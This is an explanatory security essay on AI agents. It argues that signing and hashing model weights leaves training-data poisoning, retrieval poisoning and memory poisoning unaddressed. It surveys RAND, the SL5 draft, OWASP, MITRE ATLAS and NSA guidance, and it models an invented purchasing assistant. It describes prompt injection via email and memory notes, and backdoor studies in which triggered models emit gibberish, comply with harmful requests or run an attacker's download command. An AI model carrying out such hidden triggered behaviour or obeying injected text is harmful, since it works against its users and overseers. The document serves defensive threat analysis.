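# Why Securing Model Weights Is Not Enough: Analysing Training Data, Retrieval and Memory Together in AI Agent Systems

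## What weight security protects, and what an agent adds to the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a code interpreter, and run in a loop so that its outputs become actions. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and on the text the model reads while it works. The most developed frameworks for securing AI models deal with protecting the weights, mainly from theft. But a model can still act for an attacker even if nobody has stolen or altered its weights. Someone may have corrupted its training data, or the model may later read corrupted text in a document, a web page or a stored note.

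### The parts of an agent system

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), combines them with billions of numbers called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model's architecture is the fixed set of steps in the calculation.

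Training sets those numbers, which begin as random values. A training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that followed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pre-training repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them scraped from public sources. Developers then continue with smaller, selected datasets of example answers, human ratings of answers and records of completed tasks. This later stage includes fine-tuning, and it shapes how the model follows instructions, which requests it refuses and how it uses tools. No one writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, so a reviewer cannot find a line of code that explains why the model does what it does.

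The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces an output, changes from one request to the next. For example, the context of an agent that handles purchasing for a firm holds the firm's standing instructions and an employee's request to pay an invoice. It also holds passages from contracts and price lists, which a search program adds by finding the best matches in a store of documents. This is called retrieval. The supplier's email enters the context as the output of a tool. The context may also include a memory, which is a note the agent saved in an earlier session, such as which account the supplier uses.

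All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the different parts and train models to respect the marks, but the model's computation has no hard barrier between an instruction from the owner and a sentence in a stranger's email. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text in its context as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to give one. In a chatbot the result is a bad answer, but the purchasing agent can end up making a payment. If the agent also saves a note about the transaction, the effect outlasts the session.

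### Two formulas

The argument for looking beyond the weights fits into two lines:

output = f(weights, context)

weights = Train(data)

Here *f* stands for the architecture and the program that runs it, ignoring the randomness in picking tokens. *Train* stands for the whole training procedure, including its settings and random starting values. An agent applies the output formula repeatedly. Each output triggers an action, and the result is added to the context that the next output depends on.

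Putting the training formula into the output formula gives output = f(Train(data), context). An attacker who wants a particular output can therefore alter the data before training, the finished weights, or the context afterwards. Corrupted weights affect every user of every copy of the model, whereas a corrupted document affects only the sessions in which the agent reads it. If the document is in a shared store, that can still be a great many sessions.

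The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation divides the risks of agents along similar lines, according to *Securing Sovereign AI*, a page by the security vendor TrendAI. The center lists models that encounter adversarial data while they work, models that are insecure to begin with, for example through data poisoning, and models that take harmful actions with no attacker involved. Adversarial data enters through the context, and poisoning enters through the training data. Keeping both clean would not necessarily prevent harmful actions that involve no attacker.

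### What the protections on a weights file establish

Information security has three goals. For model weights, confidentiality means that nobody has stolen or copied them, integrity means that the weights in use are exactly those the developer approved, and availability means that the model runs when its users need it. The goals are independent. A thief who copies a weights file breaks its confidentiality but not its integrity, because the original is unchanged.

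Encryption makes the weight file unreadable to anyone without the key, which protects its confidentiality in storage and in transit. The computer has to decrypt the weights to use them, so security engineers want confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a processor works on it. Only some forms of encryption also reveal whether the file has been altered. Access control limits who may read, copy or replace the file, so it protects both confidentiality and integrity, provided that the people with access are honest and no one else has taken over their accounts.

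A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from the whole file, and the slightest change to the file yields a different string. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A match between the hash of the loaded weights and a reference value therefore shows only that this is the same file the reference was computed from. A digital signature also shows that whoever holds a certain private key vouched for exactly this file.

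Hashes are good at catching direct tampering and what *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls a model swap, where an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it. Regularly comparing the model's hash with a trusted reference hash protects against a swap, which clean training data cannot do. In the output formula, this comparison fixes the first argument, the weights, to the approved weights. The context must still vary so that the model can answer different questions.

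The hash also doesn't protect against poisoned training data. If someone slips poisoned examples into the data, the developer may test the trained weights, find nothing wrong, approve them, and compute and sign their hash. Every later check then passes because the poisoned file matches the one the developer approved. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) therefore lists tampering with weights in storage or transfer separately from poisoned examples, which change the weights through training.

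Hashing the training data is also worth doing, because it shows whether anybody changed the dataset after collection. But if the poison was already on a public web page when the crawler collected it, the hash is computed over the poisoned data and won't reveal it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that during training a hash of the weights has no stable reference to compare against, since the weights change with every update.

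In a shorter essay on the same subject, Banerjee describes a researcher known for publishing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). He had posted so many of them on X that Grok 4, which was trained on data from X, dropped its guardrails when a user merely mentioned his name in a certain form. Banerjee thinks nobody intended this as an attack. Even a perfect hash check on Grok's weights would not have detected the problem.

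### RAND's framework and the SL5 draft

The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out the best-known framework for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report draws on interviews with some thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It covers only the weights of frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time, and only the risk of theft, copying or mimicry. Mimicry means rebuilding a model's abilities by other routes, for example by training a new model on its answers. The report acknowledges that integrity, availability and the security of training data are important, but leaves them out.

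RAND's report on the theft of model weights lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from guessed passwords and unpatched software through bribery and planted employees to an armed break-in and a military takeover. One category covers vectors specific to AI, including a compromised machine-learning supply chain and prompts that cause code to run. RAND deliberately left out training-data poisoning, and prompt injection unrelated to code execution, because it judged them less likely to form part of a theft. This is sensible in a report about theft, but it means that an organisation can work through all 38 vectors without considering how poisoned training data or injected prompts could steer its model.

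RAND then defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker and each including the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of what the level adds around the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access control, access logs, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Weights on servers only, keys in a management system, encrypted transport |
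| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware |

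In mid-2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable. Some of the measures also help protect integrity. SL3, for instance, includes frequent comparison of systems with a known-good configuration. But the measures were chosen to prevent theft. RAND's guide to controls, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, has the same emphasis. Its page on deployment pairs six measures for weights with catalogued threats. The explanations mention tampering several times, but all the paired threats except one, on faulty authorisation, involve theft or extraction of the model. RAND focused on secrecy again when it extended its framework in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the five-level scheme to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. It covers 44 attack vectors, and the harm it addresses is unauthorised disclosure.

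A separate group has taken up the top level and widened it. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit that works with security staff from AI laboratories, data-centre operators and government, and in March 2026 it issued version 0.1 of a standard, explicitly a preliminary draft. In it Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, name confidentiality, integrity and availability as joint objectives. They also lengthen the list of things to protect. Beside the models themselves it includes research and software, outputs that an adversary could use to copy a model, and inputs that an adversary could use to poison or backdoor one. (A backdoor is trained-in behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.)

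The draft prescribes a quarantine for those inputs. All data from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from internal systems. Automated detectors look for poisoning attempts, jailbreaks and other adversarial content, and people review what the detectors flag, or at least a sample of it. The requirement applies to anything a model might take in, including training sets, evaluation data, prompts, code, images and configuration files. The organisation also records which version of a detector screened which data, so it can rescan the data when detectors improve. AI chips with access to the weights accept only signed firmware and signed code.

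In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues identify poisoned inputs as a threat and propose a quarantine for them, but they do not claim that it works against a strong adversary. They describe reliable detection of adversarial content as an open research problem and existing measures as insufficient, and they ask organisations to invest in research.

### Whether integrity needs a framework comparable to RAND's

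Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that RAND's report addresses confidentiality, and that the market gives providers a reason to protect availability, since an outage immediately costs them revenue. But they say no framework maps the threats to integrity, defines levels of protection for it or gives concrete guidance on defending it.

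They consider the problem urgent because of how models are made. In ordinary software, an attacker has to change code, and security tools can flag the change. With a model, the attacker can change the training examples instead, which leaves no obvious trace in the weights. Poisoned data worries them most. They consider crude edits to finished weights a lesser threat, because setting weights to zero or adding noise shows up against saved checkpoints and their recorded error rates. Banerjee's essay says explicitly that protecting the training data matters most for integrity. *AI Integrity* proposes four layers of defence: secure infrastructure, auditing of data, auditing of the finished model, and "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. The paper calls all four underdeveloped.

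The claim that a framework is missing seems right in substance, if a little too absolute by now. The SL5 draft already weakens it, at least for the top level and for a laboratory's own network. The US standards body NIST has been preparing overlays for AI systems, which adjust its general catalogue of security controls. In early 2026 it was still gathering comments on an annotated outline for one of them. NIST has also drafted guidance on data centres for AI. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes the guidance's subject as the computing environment: access, management, computation and storage. These efforts address integrity in places, but none is a finished counterpart to RAND's combination of a vector list, attacker classes and graded levels.

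Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST add integrity protections to the voluntary standards that already cover confidentiality, with levels matched to the attackers in RAND's SL3 to SL5, rather than create a separate standard, because competing frameworks would fragment the requirements. Their disagreement with RAND is therefore about coverage and the order of work, which is narrower than the phrase "securing weights isn't enough" suggests.

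### The case for weights first

RAND gives two good reasons for its order. One is what a thief gains, since the weights contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a frontier model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of data and algorithmic work, and estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind the report, explains in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, out of reach of the developer's monitoring, and remove its trained-in guardrails by fine-tuning. The developer cannot get the model back afterwards. Nevo has since gone further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which proposes a national effort to bring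 American AI systems up to the highest security level.

The other reason is that weights are easier to protect. They are a single digital object under the developer's control. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them takes time and shows up on a network, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer controls much less of it.

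Because developers do not control the public web, RAND sees training data as a less tractable place to begin, while Banerjee and Aarne see an opening for an attack that needs no break-in. Both can be right. Organisations can already buy the measures in RAND's lower levels, whereas the SL5 draft and *AI Integrity* agree that nobody can reliably detect well-made poisoned data. That supports spending on the weights first, but it gives no reason to think that the remaining risk is small, since a developer learns almost nothing about its data by reaching SL3.

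Securing the weights also conflicts in practice with proving how a model was produced. RAND wants as few copies of the weights as possible, kept on a small number of closely monitored systems. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep a snapshot at every training step, with the weights before and after each update. They acknowledge the storage cost, but each snapshot would also be another set of weights to protect from theft.

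Elsewhere, the two programmes mostly address different harms. Theft gives an attacker a working copy of the model, and the developer's own users notice nothing, whereas poisoning makes the model they use work against them. RAND excludes openly published models because there is no point in guarding copies of something anyone can download, but a hospital or bank that runs one still has good reason to care whether its copy is genuine and what data it was trained on. The defences overlap more than the harms do. Access control, insider vetting and approval by several people hinder both theft and poisoning. Keeping data-filtering methods secret also helps protect integrity, because an attacker who knows them can write poisoned data that passes the filter.

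Banerjee says the size of the danger remains uncertain. He thinks testing would probably reveal a backdoor that reacts to common situations, while one that reacts only to an obscure phrase does damage only where that phrase occurs. He expects the risk to grow as models become more capable.

Even a complete integrity framework of this kind would cover only part of an agent. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers the weights, the training data and the infrastructure for training and running the model, and they would add proof of which standing instructions a deployed model has received. Neither the definition nor this addition covers the supplier's email or last month's note about a bank account. The SL5 draft does include screening of what models read at work, but at the edge of a network that has no outside connections and is built for a laboratory's internal research. A note that an agent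 writes inside such a network would seem never to cross that edge, and so would not be screened. A firm that uses an agent to answer its suppliers deliberately lets outside messages into its network.

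## Mapping every place from which content can reach the model

Security engineers plan their defences by threat modelling, a structured search for ways an attacker could misuse a system. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open community that publishes advice on software security, reduces the method to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. For an agent, even the first question takes some effort to answer, because the model may act on text from any store it can read and may later learn from text that nobody wrote as training material.

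### The inventory

The analyst lists every dataset and store whose content can reach the model's weights or context, and records five facts about each.

The most important fact about each place is who can write to it. Writers include any person, program or agent that can add or change content by any route, even people without an account. For example, anyone who knows an email address can send text to its mailbox. NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency, warns in joint guidance with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain that some training sets consist largely of links to websites. Whoever controls those websites on the day of the download decides what the dataset contains, and that may be someone who bought a domain after its previous owner let it lapse.

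The analyst then notes who reads the store and how long its content lasts. A web page usually stays in the context for one session. A saved note may last for years, and a training example has an effect for as long as anyone uses the weights or later weights built on them.

A useful record of origin identifies who wrote a passage. Many stores record only who saved the file, which is a different person when an employee uploads a supplier's contract. The last fact to record is whether the firm can roll the whole store back to an earlier date. Deleting single records helps less after an attack, because someone first has to work out which ones to delete.

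### An invented example

The rest of the analysis follows one purchasing assistant. The assistant, the firm and all their figures are invented.

The firm's assistant has 400 users, who together start 2,000 sessions a day. The firm licensed the model from a developer, and it signs the weights and checks their hash whenever a server loads them. The assistant searches 200,000 internal documents and the web. It keeps private memories for each user and shared memories for each team, and it can send email and prepare payments. Once a month the firm fine-tunes the model on 4,000 of the assistant's traces, which record what it read and did in each session. These traces cover one in fifteen of the 60,000 sessions in a 30-day month.

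Two more components handle text on its way to the model. An embedding model is a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so the search program can find passages close in meaning to a query. Filters remove unwanted documents and traces.

| Store or component | Who can write to it or change it | Who or what uses it | How long content lasts | Record of origin | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
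| Pre-training data | Anyone who publishes on the web, data suppliers, the developer | The developer's training program | As long as the firm uses this model or its successors | None that the firm can see | Only by changing model |
| Fine-tuning set | The agent, the engineers who select traces | The monthly training program | As long as weights trained on it stay in use | Session number | Yes, the firm keeps each month's set and weights |
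| Trace log | The agent, automatically | Engineers, the selection program | One year | Session number and user | No |
| Internal documents | Employees, and suppliers through an upload page | The search program, for all 400 users | Until someone deletes them | Uploader and date | Yes, by file version |
| Web pages | Anyone | Sessions that search the web | One session, unless the agent saves something | Address and time | No |
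| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Sessions that handle the message | Until someone deletes it | Stated sender | No |
| Private memories | The agent, in that user's sessions | The same user's later sessions | No expiry | Session number | Single notes only |
| Shared team memories | The agent, in any team member's session | The whole team's later sessions | No expiry | Session number | Single notes only |
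| Standing instructions and tool descriptions | Two administrators, the makers of connected tools | Every session | Until the next release | Yes, except for outside tools | Yes, except for outside tools |
| Embedding model and filters | Their suppliers, two engineers | Every search, every selection of traces | Until the firm replaces them | Version number | Yes, but a new embedding model means rebuilding the index |

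The second column is still too short, because it lists only those who write directly. In four of the rows the direct writer is the agent, and what the agent writes depends on what it has just read. So the analyst has to extend the list:

R(s) = W(s) ∪ R(t₁) ∪ R(t₂) ∪ …

Here W(s) is the set of those who write directly to store *s*, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the stores that the agent or another program reads before it writes to *s*. R(s) is the set of everyone whose content could reach *s*. The analyst starts with R equal to W for every store, applies the formula to each, and repeats until no set grows.

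For the shared team memories, W contains only the agent, but the agent reads the mailbox and the web before it writes, so R contains everyone with an internet connection. The trace log copies whatever the agent read, and engineers pick the fine-tuning set from the log, so R is just as large for both. Content from a stranger who can only send an email can therefore reach next month's weights. The standing instructions are much less exposed because the agent cannot write to them, and only the administrators and the tool makers can.

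These sets are upper bounds, because the agent may ignore the email or a filter may drop the trace. The calculation only identifies which connections exist, and an organisation with a hundred stores will still need a way to decide which deserve attention.

### Trust boundaries, insertion and activation

A trust boundary is a point where content passes between parties with different authority. Some are easy to spot on the assistant's map, such as where a supplier's file enters the document store or a prepared payment goes to the accounts department. Others lie inside the firm. A note saved in one employee's session crosses a boundary when it appears in the session of a colleague who may be allowed to order far more expensive goods, even though no outsider is involved at that moment. The selection of traces for training is another important internal boundary, because text from a single session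 can then affect all 400 users.

For each boundary, the analyst records which checks apply to content that crosses it. The hash check covers one boundary, between the firm's store of approved weights and the servers that load them. All the content in the table can reach the context without crossing that boundary.

The map should also show when malicious content enters the system (insertion) and when it changes an action (activation). In a plain prompt injection, the two nearly coincide because the agent opens a web page and follows its instructions in the same session. Stored content can activate much later. Suppose a message in March gives a false bank account for a supplier, and the assistant saves it in a shared note. Nothing bad happens until May, when a colleague asks for a payment, the assistant recalls the note, and the money goes to the wrong account. The May session contains the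 note, in the assistant's own words, but no message from the attacker.

This is the usual pattern for such stores. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that 31 of the 34 memory and retrieval attacks they catalogued take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the content. A backdoor also has a delay, between the training run and the first input that contains its trigger. The assistant's traces cannot affect the weights until the next monthly training.

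A filter that inspects content on arrival has to judge it without knowing what the agent will be doing when it reads that content again. The agent may also have gained new powers by then. For example, a note saved when the agent could only answer questions is still there after the firm connects the agent to the payment system.

Investigators need records that go back as far as the insertion, but the table shows that the invented firm doesn't always keep them that long. It keeps memories indefinitely but deletes traces after a year. If a note does damage in its fourteenth month, the trace for the session number attached to it will already have been deleted.

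### What current frameworks ask for

Several organisations publish lists of threats to AI systems that an analyst can start from, though most were designed to catalogue threats rather than to show how one store connects to another.

*ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attack techniques kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Version 2026.07 covers all three parts of the problem, with entries for poisoning training data, for poisoning the documents a retrieval system indexes, and for planting instructions in an agent's memory or in a long-running conversation. One entry is close to the distinction between insertion and activation, as it describes malicious prompts that an attacker places in a public-facing application, such as email or a ticketing system, for an AI to take in later. The entry on training data includes manipulation of feedback and of data collection, which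 would cover a planted trace.

The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each step, and the analyst has to connect the steps. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that MITRE staff mapped real incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts without continuous human oversight, to the catalogue. They then diagrammed the flow of the attacks to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. In the accompanying report, MITRE (2026) names prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration among the common ones. A purchasing firm could draw the same kind of diagram before an incident.

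OWASP covers the subject in several documents. Entry ASI06 in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025) deals with memory and context poisoning. According to *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, that entry includes the slow drift of an agent's stored knowledge through many small changes and the spread of bad memories between cooperating agents. OWASP's older list for language-model applications has separate entries for poisoned training data and for weaknesses in the vectors used for retrieval.

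The *Agentic AI* guide divides the work in a similar way. In it, OWASP starts with a reference architecture that includes long-term memory and the retrieval database, and identifies memory and tools as the two key routes of attack. It refers readers to the older list for retrieval, because it considers those problems common to all language-model applications, and also for the supply chain. This avoids repetition, but an analyst tracing one email from the mailbox into a memory and then a training set would need at least two documents and would have to work out the connection alone.

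OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate reference work, makes the connection more directly. Its chapter *Development-time threats* argues that a retrieval repository serves the same purpose as training data, because both control how the model behaves, and that the same controls therefore apply to both. The comparison holds for access and integrity but not for repair, since a firm can delete a document from the repository but cannot delete a training example from finished weights. OWASP also notes that a model trained continuously on operational data has some of its training data in the live system. It treats this as an exception, but for the purchasing assistant it happens every month. The chapter extends protection to system prompts, feedback datasets, agent configuration and stored plans.

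The joint guidance from NSA and its partners, published in May 2025, comes closest to asking for a map of how content reaches the model. The agencies want organisations to trace where data came from and log its path through an AI system in a signed ledger that can't be changed without detection. They also want new data and user feedback to be secured like training data and verified each time they enter the model. The guidance's table of six stages in an AI system's life mentions neither retrieval stores nor agent memories. A firm would have to extend the advice to them itself, which seems fairly easy, since a memory note can carry a record of its origin just as a training example can.

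| Guidance | Training | Retrieval | Memory | Connections between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS 2026.07, from MITRE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Single techniques, which analysts join into attack flows |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from OWASP | In the older list | Mainly in the older list | Yes, ASI06 | Spread across sessions and between agents |
| *Agentic AI* guide, from OWASP | In other guides | Shown in the architecture, with details in the older list | Yes | A shared architecture diagram |
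| AI Exchange chapter, from OWASP | Yes | Yes | Stored plans and configuration | Operating data that becomes training data |
| Joint data guidance, from NSA and partners | Yes | Under operating data in general | Under operating data in general | A log of the path data takes |

MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method, is broader. OWASP describes it as an extension of STRIDE, an established scheme for classifying software threats, and says it examines each architectural layer of an agent system for both traditional machine-learning threats and agentic ones. Its scope therefore includes training as well as the agent's own components. OWASP did not base its guide on MAESTRO, partly because it wanted to cover only agentic threats and partly because it worried that elaborate methods put newcomers off. That worry is fair, but the breadth is an advantage when analysing training data, retrieval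 and memory together.

OWASP recommends NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for general threats. In the division of agent risks described earlier, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation puts training and context under separate headings. The email that ends up in next month's training set belongs under both, so an analyst who uses this division should expect some threats to move from one heading to another.

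The purchasing firm could sensibly combine the agencies' log of where data has been with ATLAS's names for each step. The clearest instruction to connect the steps comes from the research literature, where Truong-Le and colleagues ask evaluators to trace the whole path from an attacker's content to a privileged action.

### Mistakes that leave gaps in the map

Outside content can reach the model through memory, so the common practice of trusting memory because it is internal is a mistake. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) warns that memory enlarges an AI system's attack surface. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help, and approved its suggestion to install missing packages. Malicious content then reached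 the agent's persistent memory and the settings for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points. It also influenced the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions. From there it could affect other projects, and it survived a restart.

In response, Anthropic stopped placing user memories in the system prompt. The co-lead calls this the right fix for that path and asks how many other tools still treat their stored state as trusted. A careless map would have missed that an installed package, as well as the user, could write to the memory. The agent itself had suggested installing the package.

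Another mistake is to leave out logs. Engineers keep them for finding faults, so diagrams tend to show them as an output of the system, if at all. Once a firm trains on its logs, they are also an input. In the running example, suppose ten people share a team memory and each starts the average five sessions a day. If the assistant loads a bad note into each of those sessions, the note appears in 1,500 traces in a month. If the firm picks its training traces at random, about 100 of the 4,000, or 2.5%, will contain the note. A selection program that prefers successful tasks could raise or lower that number, which is a reason to include the program on the map.

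Filters and embedding models are also easy to miss because they hold no documents. Someone who changes the embedding model can change which of the 200,000 documents the assistant sees without touching any of them. A filter that misses some poisoned traces lets them into training while its reports look normal. OWASP notes that the libraries that process training data run inside the development environment, where a malicious one could reach the data or the weights. Each such component needs its own row, with its supplier, its version and the people who can update it. The firm can also use the version to identify what to rescan when a filter improves, as in the SL5 draft.

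Files delivered with the model need the same care. A working model needs a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, configuration files, and code to run it, and OWASP wants integrity checks to cover all of these. In an ATLAS entry from July 2026, MITRE describes attackers who alter logic packaged with the weights, so that the software running the model adds hidden instructions or redirects its tools while the weights stay unchanged. A hash of the whole package would reveal such a change if it was made after approval. A hash of the weights alone would still match, so the purchasing firm needs to find out which hash its servers compute.

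## Analysing the training pipeline

Poison can enter the purchasing assistant's weights at two points. The developer may have trained the model on poisoned data before the firm licensed it, and the firm may do the same when it fine-tunes the model on its own traces each month. Either way, a training program turns the data into weights, someone approves and signs the result, and every later hash check passes.

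### From a web page to a signed file

Collection of pre-training data begins with a crawler, a program that downloads public web pages. Other programs extract the text, remove menus and advertisements, and discard documents that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. These filters check for quality, so a well-written poisoned document can pass them.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted text gets through. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites, and simulated this by replacing comments in pages that a crawler had already saved. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% carried comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters, which came from an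 openly documented training set. Multiplying the three gives the chance that one attempt ends up in the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The real success rate may be lower, because websites can block bots in ways that a saved page doesn't show, and other developers filter differently. The attacker can't use online advertisements, because their content doesn't appear in the text that such crawlers save.

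During pre-training, the program treats a poisoned document like any other. If the document contains a rare phrase followed by unusual text, the program adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce that text after the phrase. Clean documents rarely undo this because they don't contain the phrase, so after enough repetitions the model has a backdoor.

Post-training adjusts the model in the same way, using smaller sets of chosen examples. Unless these examples contain the trigger, they don't directly correct how the model responds to it. The developer's tests before approval usually lack the trigger too, so the model passes them and the developer signs a file that contains the backdoor.

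### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests whether a fixed number of documents is enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

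The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

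With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model they made up 0.0035%, a share more than twenty times as large, yet the effect was about the same. If the attack had required 0.1% of the larger dataset, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

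The same held for a second backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a copy saved midway through. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The backdoor took more poisoned examples to instil when many fell into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that success depends on the number of separate adjustments.

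Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them, and raising the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. For this experiment they fitted the formula

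success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where *k* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the size of the dataset. Solving for *k* shows that a hundredfold larger dataset, 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, raises the number the attacker needs by only about five. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points.

In the purchasing firm's monthly set of 4,000 traces, 50 to 90 poisoned examples would make up 1.25% to 2.25%. The bad team note from the earlier calculation would appear in a similar number of traces, about 100, but a trace that merely contains the note may teach the model much less than an example written to poison it.

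Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors at very different speeds. When Pythia's training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

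Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, or whether a more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Souly and colleagues' study makes poisoning of large models more plausible, but it doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier agent leak its memory.

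Banerjee and Aarne cite the study by Souly and colleagues for their claim that larger models are more vulnerable. The study mostly supports the weaker claim that a given number of poisoned documents works about equally well at every model size. Souly and colleagues do say that attacks become easier with scale, but only because a larger dataset offers more places to plant the same few documents. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Bowen and colleagues, who found across 24 models that larger ones learn harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

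### What post-training removes

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training. The researchers fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that made the model insert vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. But the researchers had full control of the fine-tuning, so the study left open whether an outsider could plant a backdoor through the public web.

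Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data of models with up to 7 billion weights. A backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived post-training, but one that disabled refusals mostly did not. Souly and colleagues tried to remove their German backdoors with simulated alignment training, using examples of German questions answered in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success to below 30%, and on Pythia the full set cut it almost to zero. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against, which a developer unaware of the backdoor would not.

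Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining into a working agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text and poisoned only the data for this stage. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer's terminal. This later training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards success. The backdoor was designed to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's script when the trigger appeared.

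They compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant answers the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents that state the rule as a fact. They also compared two triggers: a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and file paths containing a particular company's name, which occur on that company's machines anyway. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model gave these results after all the clean training:

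| Trigger | Declarations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| File paths with the company's name | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These percentages are the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt had the same chance *p* per attempt, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³² = 0.927, which makes *p* about 8%. If the chance varies between prompts, the average is higher. The measure suits an agent that meets the trigger many times, but 92.7% is not the chance that a single request goes wrong.

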